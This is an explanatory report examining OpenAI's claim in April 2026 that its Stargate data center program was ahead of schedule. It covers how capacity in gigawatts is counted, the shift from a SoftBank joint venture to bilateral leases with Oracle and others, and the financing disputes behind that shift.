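# OpenAI's claim that its $500 billion Stargate program is ahead of schedule

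## What Stargate is and what OpenAI said in April 2026

Stargate is OpenAI's program for obtaining the data centers that train and run its artificial intelligence models. On 29 April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a progress report, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, which said the company was "ahead of schedule" but that "the work is just beginning". When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, it committed to securing 10 gigawatts (GW) of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. It wrote in the report that it had already passed that target and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days, but that demand was growing so quickly that it needed to build more computing capacity, faster.

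That same month, the Financial Times reported that Stargate, which began as a joint venture with several funders, had become a series of bilateral agreements, according to Semafor. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had abandoned the joint venture, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI's USD 500bln "Stargate" plan to secure computing power is being reworked*.

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI nearly conceded the second in its own post, where it wrote that financing models and partnership structures "may evolve" and that what matters is "capacity coming online at scale, on time". That is a sensible test, but the milestone OpenAI had just reported meeting was for securing capacity, not bringing it online. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), which appeared within hours, explained that OpenAI had met the milestone by signing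 contracts for 10 GW.

The 3 GW added in 90 days supports the same conclusion, since nobody builds data centers that fast. OpenAI (2026) estimated six years of construction for a project of about 8 GW in Ohio that it joined that August. If the total was a little over 10 GW in late April, it was probably around 7 GW in late January. That month, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* put the program "well beyond halfway" to its goal "in planned capacity", which fits this estimate.

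The rest of the April post mostly argues for building more. OpenAI said that more compute makes better models, which attract more use, which brings in revenue that pays for more compute. It said that it and its partners were already looking at sites beyond the first 10 GW. Its main evidence was the flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, where it had trained GPT-5.5, then its newest model. OpenAI did not say how much of the 10 GW was operating.

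The count also covers only the United States, so a pause in Britain did not reduce it. Twenty days before the post, OpenAI had paused its Stargate project there, citing regulation and the cost of energy, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported.

### What a data center holds, and why its size is in gigawatts

An AI data center does its computing in rows of racks. These hold graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once, along with ordinary processors and a network fast enough to let thousands of chips work on one job. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building also needs a lot of cooling equipment. At Abilene, water circulates through sealed pipes. OpenAI says the first fill takes about two Olympic swimming pools of water per building, and it expects the finished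 campus's cooling system to use about as much water in a year as four average households.

The industry calls everything except the computers "land, power and shell". The distinction matters for Stargate because one company can pay for the shell and another for the chips inside it.

Those chips do two kinds of work, training and inference, and Abilene does both. Training creates a model. The chips process an enormous quantity of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A large training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, which means applying those numbers to a user's request. A single answer costs little, but a popular product has to produce them around the clock, and the total cost grows with every new user. A company short of compute therefore has to choose between training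 its next model more slowly and rationing the one it already sells.

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. A typical nuclear reactor generates about 1 GW, so 10 GW is the output of about ten reactors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Nvidia announce 10 gigawatt partnership for AI infrastructure*. Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025) reports that 1 GW would supply roughly 750,000 American homes and that, according to industry executives, 1 GW of computing power can cost around $50 billion. At that price, Stargate's 10 GW would cost about $500 billion, the same as the program's headline figure.

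Computing capacity is measured in watts mostly because electricity sets the limit. A site's power supply takes years to arrange and then caps the number of chips the site can run, while the chips are replaced over time. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made this point about the Ohio campus in the announcement by NVIDIA (2026), describing data centers that OpenAI can upgrade with each new generation of chips.

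A site's power capacity is a poor guide to how much computing it can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory, instead measures computing capacity in multiples of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch projects that the New Mexico site will have the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028.

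The other problem is that a gigawatt figure can refer to IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. In Ohio, SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy plan to build at least 10 GW of power generation to support 8 GW of IT power, and either number could fairly describe that campus. OpenAI did not specify in April which measure its total used, and a difference that large could move the total from one side of the 10 GW line to the other.

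### Joint venture and bilateral agreement

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a joint venture, a company that several partners own, fund and govern together. This "new company" intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Four firms were to supply the first equity. SoftBank would have financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, would be chairman.

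In a bilateral agreement, OpenAI signs a contract with one supplier without forming a shared company. The supplier raises the money and builds the data center, and OpenAI pays to use it. At the Ohio campus, for example, SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Payments will start only as finished capacity becomes available.

The two arrangements are very different for anyone who might lose money, though they may feel much the same to the people running the models. A partner in a joint venture owns part of the buildings and has a say in them, whether or not they turn out to be useful, while a tenant owes rent and owns none of them.

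OpenAI is often connected to a data center site through more than one contract. A developer builds the data center and leases it out, and a cloud provider rents out working computers. At Abilene, a group that includes the developer Crusoe puts up the buildings and leases them to Oracle. Oracle runs the Nvidia machines inside as part of its cloud service, and OpenAI uses them.

The name Stargate has come to cover all of this. When OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites in September 2025, it called Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform". In 2026 it told the Financial Times that Stargate was an "umbrella for our compute strategy", a phrase that Tom's Hardware repeated in *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. The name therefore refers both to the joint venture and to a program that includes all of OpenAI's efforts to obtain computing capacity, and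 the April claim is about the program.

### The companies

- OpenAI trains the models, sells access to them and uses the capacity.
- SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was the joint venture's lead financial partner and is also a shareholder in OpenAI.
- SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, develops both power plants and data centers, including Stargate sites in Texas and Ohio.
- Oracle, an American software company and cloud provider, agreed in July 2025 to develop up to 4.5 GW with OpenAI, a partnership worth more than $300 billion over five years.
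- MGX, an investment firm that belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, was the fourth equity funder of the joint venture.
- Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI and its cloud provider since long before Stargate, also builds campuses for it, among them one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin.
- Amazon rents computing capacity to OpenAI through its cloud business and had no role in the original venture.
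- Nvidia designs the GPUs at Abilene, will be the only supplier of computing equipment in Ohio, and has begun to lend its own credit to construction.
- Crusoe is the developer at Abilene.
- Vantage is the developer of a campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where it works with Oracle.

### Timeline

- 21 January 2025: OpenAI and SoftBank announce the joint venture, with Oracle and MGX as the other equity funders.
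- 23 September 2025: OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank name five new American sites, which bring planned capacity to nearly 7 GW. They already describe Stargate as ahead of schedule.
- February 2026: The technology news site The Information reports that the joint venture has no dedicated team and no facilities under development, according to Chen, in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*.
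- 29 April 2026: OpenAI says it has passed 10 GW.
- 22 July 2026: In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), OpenAI sets out a data center in Georgia that it is designing and developing itself, an exception to its habit of leasing from others. It is contracting for 3.2 GW of power there, for delivery between 2028 and 2032.
- 17 August 2026: OpenAI signs up for about 8 GW of IT power in Pike County, Ohio.
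- 5 November 2026: Two days after Democrats win both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data center construction, OpenAI promises to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites require and to give up non-disclosure agreements, as Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports. The next day its finance chief, Sarah Friar, says that the American expansion will go on, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).
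- 16 November 2026: Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud provider TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts, a little under half a gigawatt, over six years. The chips come from Nvidia's rival AMD.

### What the claim leaves open

Capacity can count as secured years before it is operating. OpenAI contracted for the Ohio campus in 2026, expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, and does not expect the last of it until 2032. Because of this delay, OpenAI can be ahead on contracts but short of working machines, which explains why its April post complained that it needed more compute sooner even though the company had hit its target years early.

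Whether OpenAI was ahead of schedule also depends on which deadline is used. In April 2026 it measured itself against 2029, which made it more than two years early. But in September 2025 it had said it was on course to secure the full 10 GW by the end of that year, and in January 2026 it still described itself as well past halfway, so it was a few months late by its own earlier forecast. The original announcement doesn't settle which deadline applies, because it gave a sum of money and a four-year period but no target in gigawatts.

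In January 2025, the plan was for a shared company to fund Stargate, with SoftBank in charge of the finances. Under the bilateral agreements, suppliers and their lenders put up much of the money first, and OpenAI owes them payments for years or decades afterward. In Ohio, OpenAI plans to make those payments from growing revenue and money from investors. If revenue grows too slowly, part of the loss could fall on companies that were not funders of the original venture. These include Nvidia, which has agreed to provide credit support for the land, power and building shell of the first 4.25 GW in Ohio.

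## What "ahead of schedule" was measured against

OpenAI described Stargate's target in three ways between January 2025 and April 2026. Whether the program is ahead of schedule depends mostly on which description it is measured against.

| Date | What OpenAI set out to do | Deadline | Progress it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Invest $500 billion, $100 billion of it "immediately" | Four years, so January 2029 | Construction under way in Texas |
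| September 2025 | Secure $500 billion and 10 GW | End of 2025, which OpenAI called ahead of schedule | Nearly 7 GW planned, and over $400 billion of investment over three years |
| April 2026 | Secure 10 GW | 2029 | More than 10 GW secured |

In January 2025, the $500 billion was the only target, but OpenAI's April 2026 post doesn't include any dollar amount.

The change of verb from "invest" to "secure" matters more. In January 2025 the joint venture planned to invest in building data centers, which means paying for them, mostly during construction and when the chips are delivered. By September OpenAI was talking about securing capacity, which means signing agreements for it, often years before those payments. Yet the 2029 deadline in the April post matches the end of the original four years, so OpenAI was comparing the date it finished signing with a deadline it had first set for paying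 and building.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the American sites published twelve days before OpenAI's claim, covers six sites where work began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. One, a small site in Lordstown, Ohio, has no projected completion date. Epoch AI expects the other five, all larger than 1 GW, to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, about three years after work began. At that pace, a site that OpenAI signed for in April 2026 would open around the beginning of 2029, even if construction started the next day. So if the aim is to have 10 GW running by then, OpenAI signed its last contracts on schedule, with little time to spare. It would have more time if some of the newest capacity, such as the share it is renting from Amazon, comes from data centers that are already built or partly built.

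### Where the 10 GW came from

OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it had committed to 10 GW when it announced Stargate. The written announcement from January 2025 doesn't include a gigawatt figure, and neither do OpenAI's other documents from the program's first months.

The most likely place to find a schedule is OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Large AI Data Center Projects*, which it issued on 30 January 2025 to find land and power. OpenAI told bidders only that it wanted a "multi-gigawatt" fleet, a phrase it also used that day in its *Request for Qualification (RFQ) for Architecture/Engineering Firms for Site Design Services*. It asked bidders how much power each site would have in the first quarter of 2027 and in the first quarter of 2028, both well before 2029.

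A week later, OpenAI said at a press briefing that it planned five to ten campuses of about 1 GW each, according to Deseret News (2025). Axios' *Stargate alliance makes short list of states for data center buildout* (2025) put each campus at roughly 1 GW "or greater". The plan therefore implied a total of 5 to 10 GW or somewhat more, but did not yet commit OpenAI to 10 GW. In May, Park (2025), OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, described Stargate to the Department of Energy without giving a total or a 2029 date.

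The 10 GW figure had appeared by 22 July 2025. In *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), OpenAI recalled a commitment "announced at the White House in January" to invest $500 billion in 10 GW over four years. OpenAI may well have had 10 GW in mind from the start, since it fits the industry's rule of thumb of $50 billion per gigawatt, and someone could have given the figure aloud at the White House. But the launch documents did not include it, so an outsider reading them could not have held OpenAI to 10 GW. In July, OpenAI still described the commitment as investing in that capacity, and only later as securing it.

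The request for proposals included one real schedule. OpenAI expected to select sites on 11 April 2025 and begin contract talks three days later, and at the February briefing it said it would start announcing more sites in the spring. It announced its first selections on 23 September, after reviewing more than 300 proposals from over 30 states, though it may have chosen some of them before then. In August, a month before OpenAI declared Stargate ahead of schedule, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, admitted that the project was behind schedule because of trouble selecting sites and coordinating the parties, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project*.

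### From announcement to working computers

Part of the confusion is that a gigawatt can be at any of several stages when a company counts it.

- Announced: a company has said that a site could hold this much. In September 2025 OpenAI included a "potential expansion" of 600 megawatts near Abilene among the capacity its new sites could deliver. By April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft had taken up the adjacent site.
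- Contracted: OpenAI has signed for the capacity. This is what "secured" ought to mean.
- Under construction: builders are at work, which can mean anything from clearing land to putting on a roof.
- Powered: the site has a working electricity supply, from the grid or from its own plant. A finished building without one is an expensive warehouse.
- Operating: the chips are in the racks and running OpenAI's work.

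The gaps between stages can be long, and companies report different stages. The developer Vantage, for instance, has promised the first building in Shackelford County, Texas, for late 2026. Epoch AI notes that this is when Vantage hands the building to its tenant, before the data center is fully operational. OpenAI itself asked bidders in 2025 for separate dates for each data hall's permits, ground works, structure, equipment, testing, computer installation and handover.

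OpenAI has been less careful in its public totals. It reported over 5 GW "under development" in July 2025, nearly 7 GW "planned" in September, and more than 10 GW in April 2026 against a goal of "securing" capacity. Bloomberg and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* both took the April figure to mean signed contracts. It can only mean that, because Epoch AI estimated that month that 0.6 GW was operating, and it could find only seven Stargate sites in the United States, which would total a little over 9 GW when complete.

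### How much OpenAI had secured by the end of 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI set itself a deadline of the end of that year. It has not published a total for that date, but one can be estimated from its April figures.

OpenAI had 10 GW on 29 April 2026 and had added 3 GW of that in 90 days, so it had about 7 GW on 29 January. Both figures are rounded. If the April total was between 10 and 11 GW and the additions were between 3 and 4 GW, OpenAI had between 6 and 8 GW in late January. For it to have had 10 GW by then, the April total would have to have been above 13 GW, and OpenAI would surely have said so when it was promoting its progress.

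Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed for 750 megawatts with the chipmaker Cerebras in the four weeks between the end of the year and the start of the 90 days. If OpenAI counts that deal, its year-end total was even lower. But it may also have removed canceled projects from the count between January and April. The Abilene expansion would have added 0.9 GW by Epoch AI's figures, and if OpenAI had been counting all of it in January, the upper end of the range rises to about 9 GW, which still falls short.

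OpenAI's statements from January 2026 agree with the estimate. On 15 January, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026) that the capacity it had announced put it "well over halfway" to 10 GW. It would hardly have written this if it had already reached 10 GW, so it almost certainly missed the end-2025 target. Since it had passed 10 GW by 29 April, it was at most four months late.

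In the six months before it claimed 10 GW, OpenAI repeatedly gave a figure of more than 8 GW. On 30 October 2025, its *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) put planned capacity at over 8 GW and investment at more than $450 billion. In early April 2026, OpenAI told investors that it had "identified" over 8 GW, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. On 23 April, six days before the 10 GW claim, Carroll (2026), in *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030*, described a company graphic that still showed more than 8 GW against the 10 GW commitment.

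OpenAI's capacity figures went from over 8 GW in October to about 7 GW in January, then to over 8 GW on 23 April and over 10 GW on 29 April, most likely because they count different things. "Planned" capacity seems to depend on what the sites could hold, whether or not OpenAI had signed for all of it. For example, OpenAI placed the Michigan campus inside its existing 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle, yet its planned total rose by more than a gigawatt when it announced the campus. The September total is also hard to reproduce. OpenAI said that three new Oracle sites and the Abilene expansion could deliver over 5.5 GW and that two SoftBank sites could reach 1.5 GW. Those add up to more than 7 GW, before counting the original Abilene campus or anything from the cloud provider CoreWeave, but OpenAI gave the total for everything as nearly 7 GW.

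The jump in late April is harder to explain. The graphic may have been out of date, since "over 8" was the October number. Or it may have covered only the dedicated campuses and left out capacity that OpenAI rents from general cloud providers. The Decoder reported that Amazon accounted for 2 GW of the recent additions, which would bring 8 GW to 10. In that case, OpenAI reached its target partly by widening what it counted. Its April post doesn't list the contracts, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right. Either way, OpenAI missed its end-2025 target, because 8 GW is less than 10.

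### IT power and facility power

Even a complete and accurate list of contracts would leave it unclear whether gigawatts meant IT power or total facility power. Vantage lists the Shackelford County campus at 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates its total facility power at about 2 GW, including cooling and other overhead, so about 70% of the site's power would go to computing.

The overhead is high there because of the weather and the cooling system. A closed loop saves water but uses more electricity than letting water evaporate, and the site needs enough power to keep the chips cool on the hottest afternoon of a Texas summer. A campus in Wisconsin or Michigan should need less power for cooling.

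Companies have not consistently used either facility power or IT power to report the size of Stargate's sites, so Epoch AI converted all the figures to facility power before adding them up. Suppose every site had the same ratio of facility power to IT power as Shackelford County. If OpenAI's 10 GW is facility power, it would have signed for about 7 GW of IT power. If the 10 GW is IT power, the sites would need more than 14 GW of electricity. The two units have already caused confusion over the Ohio campus, which Deutscher (2026) described as 10 GW in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, while OpenAI counts 8 GW of IT power.

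A difference in units might also explain why the Oracle sites look too big for the Oracle contract. Epoch AI's estimates for the four campuses OpenAI assigned to the 4.5 GW agreement (Shackelford County, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan) add up to 6.9 GW of facility power. Seventy percent of that is 4.8 GW, close to the contracted 4.5 GW. The match is only suggestive, since the northern sites should lose less power to cooling. If this explanation is right, Oracle and OpenAI wrote their contract in IT power, while some of the public totals used facility power.

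OpenAI missed its end-2025 target whichever unit it used, provided it used the same one in September, January and April. But the unit matters a good deal to anyone comparing OpenAI's 10 GW with a rival's figure or estimating how many chips that capacity will hold.

### Counting the same gigawatt twice

Totals much larger than 10 GW have circulated since 2025, and most come from adding up overlapping deals. OpenAI's suppliers sell it different parts of the same data center, and nearly all of them measure their deals in gigawatts. Suppose Oracle agrees to provide 1 GW of computing, and Nvidia agrees to supply 1 GW of chips for Oracle's racks. The two announcements add up to 2 GW, but OpenAI gets 1 GW of working computers. If the building's developer also announces 1 GW, the apparent total rises to 3 GW.

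The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* put OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave at more than 20 GW and, at $50 billion per gigawatt, close to $1 trillion. Most of that total seems to be 10 GW from Nvidia, 6 GW from AMD and 4.5 GW from Oracle. It may count some capacity twice, because Nvidia and AMD sell chips and Oracle rents out computers that need chips. If all of Oracle's 4.5 GW runs on chips from the other two agreements, the three deals provide 16 GW. The total cost would also fall by about $225 billion, because the $50 billion per gigawatt already includes the chips. The chips also need data centers, and OpenAI had planned less than 7 GW of those at the time.

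Some chip deals do add capacity. Cerebras will host its own machines for OpenAI, so its 750 megawatts come with a building and a power supply. Under the TensorWave agreement of November 2026, according to Dina, OpenAI will rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips from a cloud provider. That is new capacity for OpenAI, but if the chips also count toward AMD's 6 GW, adding the two deals would count them twice. The safe method is to count the contracts that give OpenAI working computers, and to treat chip-only agreements as supplying chips for that capacity.

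OpenAI seems to have left chip deals out of its own Stargate totals. It announced the 10 GW partnership with Nvidia on 22 September 2025, and the next day it put Stargate at nearly 7 GW. If it had included the Nvidia deal, it would already have met its target. This is decent evidence that the 10 GW figure from April 2026 also excludes that deal, although nobody outside the company can rule out smaller overlaps without a list of contracts.

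### The claim under each yardstick

Spending is the hardest measure to check. At a steady pace, $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year, or about $160 billion by the end of April 2026. Construction spending usually starts slowly, so a smaller sum would not prove that the program was late. OpenAI's totals of $400 billion and $450 billion are for investment it expected over the following three years, and money raised so far is also different from money spent. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 0.6 GW that Epoch AI considered operational at Abilene represents about $30 billion, excluding spending on unfinished sites.

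Estimates of operating capacity also vary. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says that an Amazon campus built for OpenAI's rival Anthropic had just over 1 GW in March 2026, five times as much as Stargate, which implies about 0.2 GW for Stargate. The sources disagree partly over how many buildings at Abilene were running. Epoch AI counted four in April, while Cleanview found that the third and fourth were still not online in June, although building permits gave March as their completion date.

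The number is higher if Stargate means all of OpenAI's computing, as the company now uses the name. OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 GW available in 2025, three times as much as the year before, according to Quartz (2026). That figure includes every supplier, and OpenAI did not limit it to the United States. If capacity kept tripling every year, OpenAI would pass 10 GW in 2027, well before the deadline. The memo's forecast of capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts within a year was about as optimistic. Epoch AI's dates for the Stargate campuses are later. It expects Abilene to reach its full 1.2 GW in the third quarter of 2026 and most of the rest to be complete only at the end of 2028.

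| Yardstick | Target | Where OpenAI stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | $500 billion by January 2029 | Over $450 billion planned by October 2025, with no total for money spent in the April 2026 post | Unproven |
| Gigawatts contracted, by the September 2025 deadline | 10 GW by the end of 2025 | About 7 GW in late January 2026 | Almost certainly missed, by four months at most |
| Gigawatts contracted, by the April 2026 deadline | 10 GW by 2029 | Over 10 GW in April 2026, and about 8 GW more in Ohio since August | Met more than two years early |
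| Gigawatts operating | 10 GW by 2029, if the target means working capacity | 0.2 GW (Cleanview) to 0.6 GW (Epoch AI) at Stargate sites in spring 2026, and 1.9 GW from all suppliers in 2025 (Quartz) | Not yet due, and mostly still to be built |

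## The joint venture and why it stalled

The $500 billion was originally a target for a new company that OpenAI would only partly own. Its four funders were to provide the initial equity, the money that buys a share of a company and takes the first losses. SoftBank would run the finances and OpenAI the operations, with Masayoshi Son as chairman. OpenAI also named five technology partners in the announcement: Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI itself and Arm, a chip designer that SoftBank controls.

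The partners announced the company before agreeing on how much of it each would own. Three weeks later, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told analysts that the ownership shares were still under discussion, according to SoftBank Group's *FY24Q3 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025). One analyst asked whether the $500 billion was close to a commitment by SoftBank. Goto called it "a plan" and said the partners might not fully achieve it.

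### What the venture was for

In January 2025 OpenAI was losing a lot of money and had no credit rating, yet it wanted data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Lenders recover loans that large from many years of rent, so they care a great deal about who the tenant is. The joint venture offered them some protection because SoftBank and the other owners would also put their own money at risk.

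Goto outlined a plan in which each data center would be a separate project with its own schedule and loans, an arrangement bankers call project finance. The owners would put in some equity, and the rest would come in layers. Senior lenders are repaid first, so they accept the lowest interest. Mezzanine lenders are repaid next and charge more, followed by holders of preferred equity. The owners get whatever remains. If a campus earned less than planned, SoftBank and its partners would lose money before any bank did, so a cautious bank might agree to finance a building with a risky tenant.

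The owners' reported commitments were small compared with the whole plan. Waters (2025), in *OpenAI, Oracle Expand AI Infrastructure Partnership*, cites reports that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion. That $38 billion would cover more than a third of the first $100 billion but less than 8% of the $500 billion. OpenAI would have had to raise its $19 billion from investors, and its biggest new investor that year was SoftBank.

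OpenAI was also the only planned customer. When an analyst asked whether OpenAI would sign a guarantee to use the data centers, Goto said it was too early to discuss contracts. SoftBank's equity could absorb some losses, but the rent would still come from OpenAI.

The venture was also meant to simplify the supply chain by replacing the usual separate contracts with one company. As late as August 2025, Goto assumed that the venture would handle everything, including the GPUs, according to SoftBank Group's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025). But several partners also had something to sell it. SoftBank owned about 90% of Arm and had SB Energy to build power plants, while Oracle rented out computers. In February an analyst asked whether SB Energy would have to bid for Stargate work on the same terms as other power companies. Goto didn't answer directly, and within six months SB Energy's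 role had become a source of conflict.

### Six months without a data center

Oracle's executives were the first to show publicly how little the partners had settled. In March 2025 its chairman, Larry Ellison, said that Oracle had not yet signed any Stargate contracts but expected a large one "fairly soon", Data Center Dynamics reported. In June its chief executive, Safra Catz, told analysts that Stargate "is still in formation", according to CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*. Ellison added that if Stargate turned out as advertised, Oracle's forecast for its backlog of contracts would prove too low, so Oracle was not counting on the full plan. But Catz said that some of Oracle's business with OpenAI was very much part of its future, Asianet Newsable reported.

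On 21 July the Wall Street Journal reported that the new company had not completed a single deal for a data center (Brown and Jin, 2025, *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off*). The partners now hoped to build one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio, instead of investing $100 billion "immediately". According to Siegler's *'Stargate' Gazing*, which quotes more of the newspaper's report, SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about where to build, and in particular about how much to build on sites tied to SB Energy. Meanwhile Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed deals with other operators.

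OpenAI and SoftBank replied that they were advancing projects in several states and "moving at hyperscale and speed". In a statement to CNBC, which Waters quotes, they said they were working urgently on "site assessments". Companies assess sites before they sign for them, so the statement did not contradict the Journal's main finding.

SoftBank first conceded the delay on 7 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025). More than six months after the launch, Goto said he expected "concrete" negotiations over the venture's first site to begin soon. Besides blaming slow site selection and the number of parties, he told analysts on a call that day that SoftBank and OpenAI each had their own lists of candidate sites and were still working out which should come first.

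Little money had gone into the venture either. An analyst on the call pointed to ¥96.3 billion, roughly $650 million, that SoftBank had invested in the quarter to June. Goto said most of it had gone to Stargate and was a relatively small contribution to get the project started. Even if all of it had gone to Stargate, it would have been less than 1% of the $100 billion. The quarrels may not have been the only cause of the delay, since Bloomberg had reported in May that economic uncertainty over tariffs was holding up SoftBank's financing talks, according to Siegler.

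### How the name outgrew the company

Before the joint venture existed, Microsoft and OpenAI used the name Stargate for a plan of their own, Siegler notes. By July 2025, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, SoftBank held the trademark, but OpenAI was already using the name for sites in Abilene and Denton, Texas, in which SoftBank had no part. Work at Abilene had started before OpenAI was involved.

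The day after the Journal's report, OpenAI announced its 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle as part of Stargate, although SoftBank was not financing any of that capacity. In the same post, OpenAI officially widened the definition of Stargate to include its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, but did not mention MGX.

SoftBank was slower to adopt this definition. On the August call, Goto first said he viewed the separate dealings between Oracle and OpenAI as distinct from Stargate. When another analyst asked about the 4.5 GW agreement, he said SoftBank had not yet decided whether deals that didn't involve it were part of Stargate. Excluding Oracle's 4.5 GW would reduce the total OpenAI claimed in April 2026 from just over 10 GW to about 6 GW.

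By 23 September SoftBank had accepted OpenAI's definition of Stargate. It published a joint release with OpenAI and Oracle that used this definition and counted the Oracle agreement. That week, OpenAI executives described Stargate as covering almost everything the company did with AI chips and data centers, including projects that began months before the launch, according to InnovationAus' *OpenAI, under pressure to meet demand, widens scope of Stargate*. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that the plan now included both data centers OpenAI would build itself and capacity it would rent from cloud providers. Under this definition, Stargate could succeed even if the joint venture never built anything.

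### OpenAI's attempt to own its data centers

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Information, OpenAI employees began looking for sites right after the White House launch, without waiting for SoftBank. They wanted sites that could hold 800 megawatts to 1.2 GW each, with much of the power available in 2026 and 2027. Executives discussed making Stargate a separate entity that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI, and some of them saw it purely as a way to raise money. The early search for sites would explain why Goto was dealing with two lists of them by August.

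The plan failed because of the lenders. They would not back projects of that size for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI could have borrowed on its own, but only at a significant premium. On $50 billion of debt, roughly the cost of 1 GW, every extra percentage point of interest costs $500 million a year. Lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease.

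The joint venture's main purpose was to make lenders comfortable with OpenAI. Oracle could do that by signing a lease, without anyone first having to agree on who owned what share of a new company. This is probably the best single explanation of why the venture stalled.

The partners disagreed over ownership, control, location and structure, and several of these disputes came to a head over a 1 GW campus in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI hoped the campus would be the first data center it built for itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Son, in sessions that reportedly lasted hours.

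OpenAI and SoftBank announced a compromise on 9 January 2026. Each invested $500 million in SoftBank-backed SB Energy, which would build and own the campus. OpenAI would lease it and control the design, including how the chips are grouped and connected, the cooling, the racks and the power equipment. This arrangement is close to the original division between finance and operations, but it covers only one campus and does not include Oracle or MGX.

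The original division between financial and operational responsibility was less clear than it sounded, because most decisions about a data center are both. A different cooling system changes the cost, and a cheaper site may get its power a year later. Chen lists leadership, structure and financial responsibility among the matters on which the partners remained deadlocked, although the founding announcement had assigned two of the three.

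### The venture in early 2026

In February 2026 The Information reported that the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centers. It cited three people involved in what it called a "shelved idea", according to The Decoder, and OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank all declined to comment. The Information wrote in its newsletter that the running joke in the industry, even inside OpenAI, was that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe". In the same reporting, Chen put OpenAI's progress at the end of 2025 at about 7.5 GW of the 10 GW target, slightly above the roughly 7 GW implied by OpenAI's own later figures.

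OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already explained the change of approach at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. She said the company was working with partners to protect its balance sheet and that owning data centers remained a long-term goal.

On 16 March, The Information's *Org Charts* reported that OpenAI had appointed new infrastructure leaders after deciding to rent more servers from large cloud providers rather than build its own data centers. It split the work into three groups, responsible for the technical design of data centers, commercial partnerships and managing the facilities it uses. Sachin Katti, a former Intel executive who had joined in November 2025, took charge of all three. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*, Katti acknowledged that lenders were "very conservative"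 because they feared a boom and bust. He also said that construction runs on a three-year cycle, while OpenAI's needs change every three months.

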